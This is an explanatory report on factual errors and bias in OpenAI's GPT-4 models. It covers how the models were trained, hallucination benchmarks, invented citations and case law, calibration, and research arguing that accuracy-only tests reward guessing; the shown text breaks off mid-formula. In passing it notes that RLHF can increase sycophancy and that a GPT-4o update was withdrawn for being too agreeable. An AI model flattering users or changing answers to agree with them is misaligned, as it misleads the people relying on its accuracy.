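# Bias and factual error in GPT-4 and the safeguards against them

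## GPT-4, how it is trained, and what counts as an error or a bias

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. OpenAI released it in March 2023. It accepts text and images and responds in text, and the general public used it mainly through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of human test takers on a simulated US bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

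OpenAI warned in the same document that the model was "not fully reliable". It sometimes invents facts, and it has biases that the company had tried to correct but could not yet fully describe. The report came with a system card, which describes the risks that OpenAI and more than 50 outside experts found before release and the measures taken against them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole family of models, lists false statements and uneven behaviour across populations among the limitations that persist in every generation.

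### The GPT-4 models and their present status

OpenAI also used the GPT-4 name for later models. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper version that could take in much more text at once. GPT-4o added sound, so users could hold spoken conversations with it. GPT-4.1 was meant mainly for software developers, and Afridi and colleagues stress that it can handle very long documents. GPT-4.5 came out as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as the company's largest chat model up to that time. Some of these models also had smaller, cheaper versions with "mini" or "nano" in the name.

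People use the models through ChatGPT or through the API, which lets other organisations' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. OpenAI withdrew the models from ChatGPT and the API on different dates, so a model that is no longer available in ChatGPT may still be used in another organisation's product.

| Model | First release | End in ChatGPT | End in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
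| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | no separate date | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | May 2025 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 27 June 2026 | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

The date of GPT-4's retirement from ChatGPT comes from a release note quoted in *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. When OpenAI (2026) announced the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it noted that only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. Business customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT now uses GPT-6, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026.

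OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the last day of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in the API, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later that both had been shut down. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are still in service at the end of 2026. OpenAI lists all four as "deprecated", meaning it has announced their retirement but they still work until they are shut down. A few speech and transcription models with GPT-4o in their names have a separate timetable that runs to February 2027.

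A figure for error or bias applies to one dated version of a model. Outside researchers can no longer check a measurement made on the GPT-4 of 2023 by sending the same questions to the same model through the standard API. A model's behaviour could also change under the same name while it was in service. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update four days later because the answers had become too agreeable.

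### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To write an answer, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting each next token in passages of existing text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually followed slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty rises from about 0.7 when *p* is one half to about 4.6 when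 *p* is one in a hundred.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on text from public sources, such as the internet, and on data it had licensed. Nearly all of this text dated from before the end of September 2021. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or how it assembled the training data, so outsiders who want to trace an error or a bias to its origin have to work from the model's behaviour.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because questions on the internet are followed by both. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For this step, OpenAI used the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper on earlier models called InstructGPT.

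The method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with supervised fine-tuning. Human trainers write the answers they would like to see to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The trainers then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI uses many such rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives an answer a score that estimates how much the average trainer would like it. In the last step, GPT-4 writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes GPT-4's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

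RLHF can make a model much more useful to its users. In the InstructGPT work, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But RLHF seems to add little knowledge. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF and found that the two versions did equally well on average. The reward is also an estimate of approval, and people can approve of false answers. A trainer who doesn't notice a wrong date, for example, will rank the answer as though the date were right.

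### False statements, abstention and calibration

People commonly call a model's false statements "hallucinations". OpenAI used the term in the system card with some reluctance, noting that it may suggest a human mind and so mislead people about how the model works. The card distinguishes two kinds of hallucination.

A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a user tells the model to rely only on a given text and the model adds something the text does not contain. OpenAI's example is a summary that includes information missing from the original article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false claim about the world, made without reference to any supplied text. GPT-4's answer to one test question in the technical report comes close to this. The question asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, first name Elvis, whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley,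 but the right answer was Perkins, because Presley's father was not an actor.

Closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations need different checks. Someone checking a summary, which is a closed-domain task, needs only the original article, and any detail the summary adds counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Checking an open-domain claim about the world requires outside evidence, which may be hard to find or in dispute. For closed-domain cases, OpenAI used human reviewers and GPT-4 itself as a classifier. For open-domain cases, it collected real answers that had been flagged as not factual and wrote a correct version of each where it could.

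A model can also abstain, which means giving no specific answer, such as by saying "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but the first gets the other 40 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Accuracy, which counts only correct answers, is the same for both, even though the first gave four times as many wrong answers. Abstention differs from refusal, in which the model turns down a request because of a rule about content, and from hedging, in which it answers but adds cautions.

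To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. It took the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each of the options A to D as the confidence, grouped the results by confidence, and compared each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but calibration was much worse after post-training.

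These confidences are probabilities inside the model that ordinary ChatGPT users never see. The assured tone of the model's answers is a poor guide to these probabilities.

### Three kinds of bias harm

Bias is harder to define than error because there is often no reference text or established fact to check an answer against. In the system card, OpenAI described bias by the harm it does, naming harms of representation, allocation and quality of service.

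A model causes harms of representation when its answers stereotype a group, demean it, or treat its standing as open to debate. For example, some versions of GPT-4 hedged when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Such an answer may contain no insult or false statement, but it is still harmful because it presents a settled right as a matter of reasonable disagreement.

Allocation concerns who gets what. If an employer used GPT-4 to rank job applicants, and it ranked equally qualified people lower when their names suggested a particular ethnic group, those applicants would lose interviews. OpenAI's testing before release focused on representation and barely covered this kind of harm. The company instead called for careful evaluation across groups before anyone used GPT-4 in such decisions, and it banned some uses, including high-risk government decisions in policing, criminal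 justice, migration and asylum.

Quality of service means how well the system works for different people. GPT-4 performed worse in some languages, so it served speakers of those languages less well. Refusals can have a similar effect. OpenAI gives the example of a model that refuses to write discriminatory content about one group but writes it about another.

A single answer can show a harm of representation, but unequal allocation and unequal service can be detected only by comparing answers. Researchers therefore often use paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail such as a name. The findings also depend heavily on who judges the answers. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced how they examined the model's politics and values.

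### When one sentence is both false and biased

In a footnote to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that bias and misinformation are "often deeply intertwined" and that drawing a line between them can narrow the view of the problem. For example, in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models about misconceptions that some medical trainees hold about race. According to the summary in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, a later study of cancer and chatbots, GPT-4 was among the models that gave race-based answers about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function.

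The claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people is false, so it is an open-domain hallucination when a model asserts it. It also repeats an old stereotype about a group, which is a harm of representation, and if a doctor acted on it in choosing a treatment, it would become a harm of allocation too. Whether a researcher records it as an error or a bias depends mostly on which of the two the study was designed to count.

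Errors and biases overlap only partly, so a safeguard against one can miss the other. A fact-checker with a good medical source would flag the sentence about skin, but it would find nothing to correct in the hedged answer about women's votes or in a ranking of job applicants, which makes no factual claim. A test for bias would miss the Elvis Presley error.

### OpenAI's advice for high-stakes use

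OpenAI tried to reduce both problems inside the model, mainly through further training, and reported progress. In the technical report, it still told users to take great care with the output when the stakes are high. Depending on the application, it suggested "human review, grounding with additional context, or avoiding high-stakes uses altogether".

Human review means that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it, which helps only as far as that person does not trust the model too much. Grounding means giving the model relevant documents along with the question. This makes an open-domain task closer to a closed-domain one, so a reader can at least compare the answer with the documents. Avoiding high-stakes uses altogether removes the risk, but also gives up the benefit of using the model for them.

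These measures add to what OpenAI had done inside the model, without changing its weights. The hospital, law firm or public office that uses the model has to do the work and pay for it. OpenAI gave no figures with its advice, so an organisation that followed it in 2023 had to find out for itself how many errors a reviewer or a set of documents would remove.

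## Factual errors in GPT-4 answers: kinds and frequency

Published error rates for the GPT-4 models run from about 1% to more than 60%. Most of the spread comes from which questions researchers ask and how they count errors. A question about who won an obscure award gives the model one chance to be right, while a long answer about a famous person contains many statements that are easy to get right.

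### Kinds of factual error

The simplest kind of error is a wrong short fact, such as a name, date or number. OpenAI's SimpleQA test consists only of questions about such facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test's grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, and the paper's example of an incorrect answer is "Virgil van Dijk". Van Dijk was also in the Dutch team, so the mistake looks plausible to anyone who did not see the match. Other wrong facts are popular misconceptions, which a separate test, TruthfulQA, covers.

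GPT-4 models also invent sources. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health, and some of the references it gave matched no real publication. Many of these included a working DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that led to an unrelated article.

In law, ChatGPT has invented cases and judges' opinions. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) mentions that it once produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 US Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage, although Ginsburg had voted with the majority. The paper also mentions a Manhattan lawyer who faced sanctions over a brief with fictional citations that ChatGPT had generated. Both examples date from 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 as well as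 GPT-4, so the older model may have been responsible.

GPT-4 can get biographical details about real people wrong. Its mistake about Elvis Presley's father is a small example. Such an error is harder to notice in a full biography because correct statements surround it.

Details in a summary that are not in the source text are closed-domain hallucinations. Dahl and colleagues point out that these would be especially harmful when a lawyer uses a model to summarise a court's opinion or extract the key points of an opponent's brief.

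A model can also answer as if a user's false premise were true. Dahl and colleagues asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it has never overruled, and asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented. An answer that supplies a year or describes the dissent confirms the user's mistake and adds a false detail.

Finally, some answers are wrong because the facts changed after GPT-4 was trained. Nearly all of the original GPT-4's training text was written before June 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion. If GPT-4 answered without consulting newer sources, it could therefore present *Roe* as still in force.

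### Short questions: OpenAI's internal tests and SimpleQA

When it released GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model with GPT-3.5 on internal tests. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. These gains are large, but they do not show how many errors remain. A 19-point gain could be a rise from 40% to 59% or from 75% to 94%, and the first would leave almost seven times as many errors as the second.

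SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in November 2024, gives error rates, and anyone can run it. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer. Examples include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on what date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold in the United States (23 October 2018). Human trainers wrote the questions and linked each answer to a supporting web page. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions for which the two answers matched. They also excluded questions whose answers change over time, so SimpleQA does not measure how often a model gives outdated facts.

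The SimpleQA questions are hard on purpose. While writing them, the trainers looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly GPT-4 models of various dates, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A GPT-4 model's score on SimpleQA therefore understates how often it is right about facts in general. The difficulty does not seem limited to OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used in the filtering, also scored low.

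A ChatGPT model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that contains a hedged error still counts as incorrect, for example if it names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too. To test the answer key, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. From the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources contradict each other.

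GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and left 1.0% unattempted. The smaller GPT-4o mini got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly but left 35.0% unattempted, so it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. GPT-4o was right more often when it stated higher confidence, but it consistently overstated its chances of being right. In another test, they asked each question 100 times. The more often GPT-4o repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. Someone who asks a question only once cannot use this sign of reliability.

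OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports better results for GPT-4o on SimpleQA without web access, with 44% of answers correct and 52% wrong. OpenAI notes that its figures for models still in service come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The higher accuracy is probably due to updates made to GPT-4o between the two tests, although OpenAI does not explain the gap.

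### Long answers

Short questions do not measure how many errors a model makes in long answers. To measure this for the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used two public sets of prompts. LongFact contains prompts for detailed answers about specific objects, such as people or places, or about broad concepts. FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model split each answer into claims and checked them on the web.

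Without browsing, GPT-4o got 0.9% of its claims wrong on LongFact's concepts, 1.1% on its objects and 5.6% in the FActScore biographies, according to OpenAI. The o3 model, which reasons at length before it answers, got 24.2% of its claims wrong in the biographies.

GPT-4o's rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 52% from SimpleQA. In a long answer, the model can keep to well-documented facts, and every true but obvious statement lowers the rate. The rates are also per claim, so at 5.6%, a biography with 20 claims would contain about one false claim on average.

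GPT-4o made more errors on prompts chosen to resemble those of real ChatGPT users. OpenAI reported that even when GPT-4o had browsing turned on, a grading model found errors in 12.9% of its claims and at least one major error in 20.6% of its answers. These figures are approximate, since people who independently judged the same claims for OpenAI agreed with the grading model on 75% of them. In the disagreements that OpenAI staff examined, the grading model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

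### Invented references in literature reviews

References are easier to check than most claims because a publication either exists or does not. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

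Two years later, Linardon and colleagues found a similar rate for GPT-4o, though with different topics and prompts. In June 2025 they asked it for six reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Each disorder had one general overview and one review of digital treatments. The researchers classed a reference as invented only after searching several databases and then checking the journal issue where the article should have been.

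GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 references (19.9%). Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained at least one mistake, most often a wrong DOI. The other 77, or 44% of all references, were real and accurate. Linardon and colleagues describe "nearly two-thirds" of the references as invented or inaccurate, but by their counts it was 99 of 176, or 56%.

The share of references that GPT-4o invented varied widely by topic, from 6% on depression to 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder had the highest share, with 11 of 24 references invented. Linardon and colleagues suggest that models' training data contain less text on little-studied or specialised topics. This explanation fits the gap between depression and the other two disorders. It does not explain why, for body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three, the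 specialised review had a lower share of invented references (4 of 17) than the general one (10 of 31). With only six reviews, each written once, chance could account for some of these differences.

### Questions about court cases

Dahl and colleagues tested what models know about US federal case law without the legal databases that some research tools add. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of court: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They asked GPT-4 and three other models 14 kinds of question about the cases, sending each model more than 200,000 queries. The GPT-4 version was a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo.

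The researchers could check answers against existing records for nine kinds of question, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion. GPT-4 answered these questions falsely 58% of the time. That was the lowest rate among the four models, and the highest was 88%, for Meta's Llama 2. The researchers did not count abstentions as false answers, but the models rarely abstained.

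The other five kinds of question, such as those about a case's central holding (the legal principle it established), had no ready answer key. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, at a setting that lets the model's answers vary, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers cannot both be true, so each contradiction reveals an error. The method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. Across the models, that minimum was 63% for questions about the central holding.

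Some of the better results are less impressive than they look. The models did best when asked whether a case exists, but they tended to answer "yes" whether or not it was real, and the main test included only real cases. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, they were wrong about half the time, little better than random guessing.

The models erred most often on district court cases and least often on Supreme Court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they did better on prominent ones and worst on the oldest and newest. The random sample included many obscure cases, so a lawyer who asks about a landmark decision should see an error rate below 58%, while a person without a lawyer who has a dispute in a local district court is likely to see a higher one. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risks are highest for the people who would benefit most from cheap legal help.

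When tested with false premises, the models accepted invented overrulings more often than invented dissents. Llama 2 seemed to do very well, often only because it falsely said that the case or the judge did not exist.

GPT-4's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Dahl and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and found it was 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.099 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's confidence was therefore the less reliable of the two, although it made fewer errors. All the models tended to be overconfident.

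### Why "hallucination rates" differ

OpenAI reports a 52% "hallucination rate" for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same term for a different fraction. The two can be compared using GPT-4o's results in the GPT-5 system card, which amount to 44 right answers, 52 wrong answers and 4 abstentions per 100 questions.

The error rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions:

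52 / 100 = 52%

Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it, the hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. SimpleQA has no grade for partially correct answers, so *p* is zero and the rate is:

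52 / (52 + 4) = 93%

Of the 96 answers the model actually gave, 52 (54%) were wrong. Someone who has just received an answer may care about this third figure.

The table applies the first two formulas to several SimpleQA results. The last column shows the rate by Artificial Analysis's definition.

| Model and source | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
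| GPT-4o, Wei and colleagues | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | 44% | 52% | 4% | 52% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wei and colleagues | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 36% | 51% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini, OpenAI | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 33% |

The hallucination rate in the last column measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct answer, so it is a poor guide to overall accuracy. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and the other 5 wrong would have an error rate of 5% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained.

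### Leading models in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's own test, began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model must answer from memory, without a search tool, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. According to Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about half of all the questions.

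The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version, v1.1. On this version, the hallucination rates of leading models range from 4% to 59%. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November figures of 55% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

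These rates are not directly comparable with the 93% for GPT-4o, which comes from a different set of questions. A model's rate also depends on its settings. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. OpenAI's models have improved on this measure since the summer, despite the recent rise. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

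A model can have a low hallucination rate without being the most knowledgeable. Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% hallucination rate applies only to the remaining 42%, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, five times Carbon's, but it gave only about two and a half times as many wrong answers.

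The choice between the two models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which favours Fable 5.2 over Carbon by 67 to 54. Wei and colleagues suggest that users choose a penalty to suit their purpose. With these figures, Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three times the credit for a right one.

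## How training produces confident false answers

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) traces confident false answers to two parts of a model's development. Pretraining leads a model to state wrong facts even when its training text contains no errors. Post-training does not remove the problem because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. The same four researchers, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, published an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025.

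### The Is-It-Valid problem

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text whose statements aren't labeled true or false. To work out which errors this should cause, Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the texts in this problem come from the same source as the training data, and they assume these are all valid. The other half are randomly selected plausible errors. For example, "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error.

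A language model can do this sorting because it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text if the probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The researchers prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts in the Is-It-Valid problem that the model labels wrongly.
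- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often real training text falls above the threshold and how often the model's own text does.

The factor of two arises because errors fill half of the mixture in equal shares, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model wrongly accepts an error when it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the mixture. The model therefore writes the error more than twice as often as it appears there.

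The other kind of mistake is to reject a valid text. Valid texts are twice as common in the training source as in the mixture, and a calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training source does. At most |V| valid texts fall below the threshold, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability below the threshold goes to errors.

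For example, the bound can be calculated for a person whose birthday never appears in the training data. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V| is 1 and |E| is 364. With no evidence for any date, a model might give each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

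If δ is large, the bound allows a model to make few or no errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes none, but it imitates its training text very poorly. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose 40% of training text falls above the threshold but only 30% of the model's own text does. Raising all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would then lower the penalty that pretraining minimises, and a well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left.

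### One-off facts and the 20% example

A good model can learn to avoid spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. It can only memorise birthdays, which follow no pattern, so its errors about them depend on how many are missing from its data.

Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The share of items that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

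Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday is not in the data at all. A calibrated base model still names a date for these people, and the date is almost always wrong, so the model should get at least about 20% of the new questions wrong. It could still answer correctly about the people whose birthday appears once, because it could memorise those dates.

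The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is also about half a point if there are a billion examples, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 19% wrong. With only a million examples, the third term is 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

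The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. The model memorises every answer in the data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A base model can learn how often people abstain without learning to tell when it doesn't know the answer.

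The theorem describes idealised facts, whose answers are random and can each be written in only one way. Still, Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. That link also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since training text mentions every capital many times.

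Invented references are harder to attribute to facts that appear only once in the training data. Websites, CVs and other publications repeat the details of a published article, so few articles should appear only once. GPT-4 nevertheless invented 18% of the references in Walters and Wilder's test. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

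### GPT-4's calibration before and after RLHF

Post-training could reduce these errors by moving probability from wrong guesses to "I don't know". The model's probabilities would then no longer match its training text, so its calibration error, δ, would rise even though it gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-4's calibration also got worse after post-training, but the GPT-4 models still rarely abstained in the tests of short facts and court cases.

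OpenAI's calibration plots, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce in their preprint, show that GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. The plots use multiple-choice questions that gave GPT-4 no way to abstain, so the loss of calibration means only that its probabilities became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretraining tends to correct mismatches between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its training penalty by giving its favoured answers less probability. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward, and doing so doesn't require confidence to match accuracy.

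The Apple researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments on several families of models. They asked each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the largest group's share of the answers as the measure of the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

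The clearest comparison used three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses people's choices between answers without a separate reward model, and it was significantly miscalibrated.

Other results are mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models of every size tested. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning damaged a Qwen3 model's calibration and that further training on example answers repaired it. The effect seems to depend on the training method and on how researchers measure confidence.

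GPT-4's calibration also varied with the subject. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at the same probability. On court cases, Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better calibrated than GPT-4.

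*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap of 21.2 percentage points between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy. The paper's method cut the gap to 7.0 points using a much smaller pretrained model, without changing GPT-4o's weights.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training improves accuracy but worsens calibration because developers test for accuracy and usually don't measure calibration. The paper adds that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model changes its answers to agree with the user.

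### Why guessing wins on most tests

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, however small its chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it answers "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

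Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which scores answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some false statements could get a 5 or 6.

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and which versions to release. Over time, these choices favour models that guess, even though a test does not change a model's weights by itself.

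OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two small models show how much the scoring matters. The table's last three columns give the points per 100 questions when the penalty for each wrong answer is zero, one or three points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

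o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores 47 points lower. Both models then score below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would outscore them. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point would reverse the ranking of the two models.

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it knew more or only because it guessed more. They found that the older model's lead came from guessing. Under the usual instructions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

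### Setting the penalty

A penalty can be set so that a model should answer only above a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability *c* of being right, its average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × L

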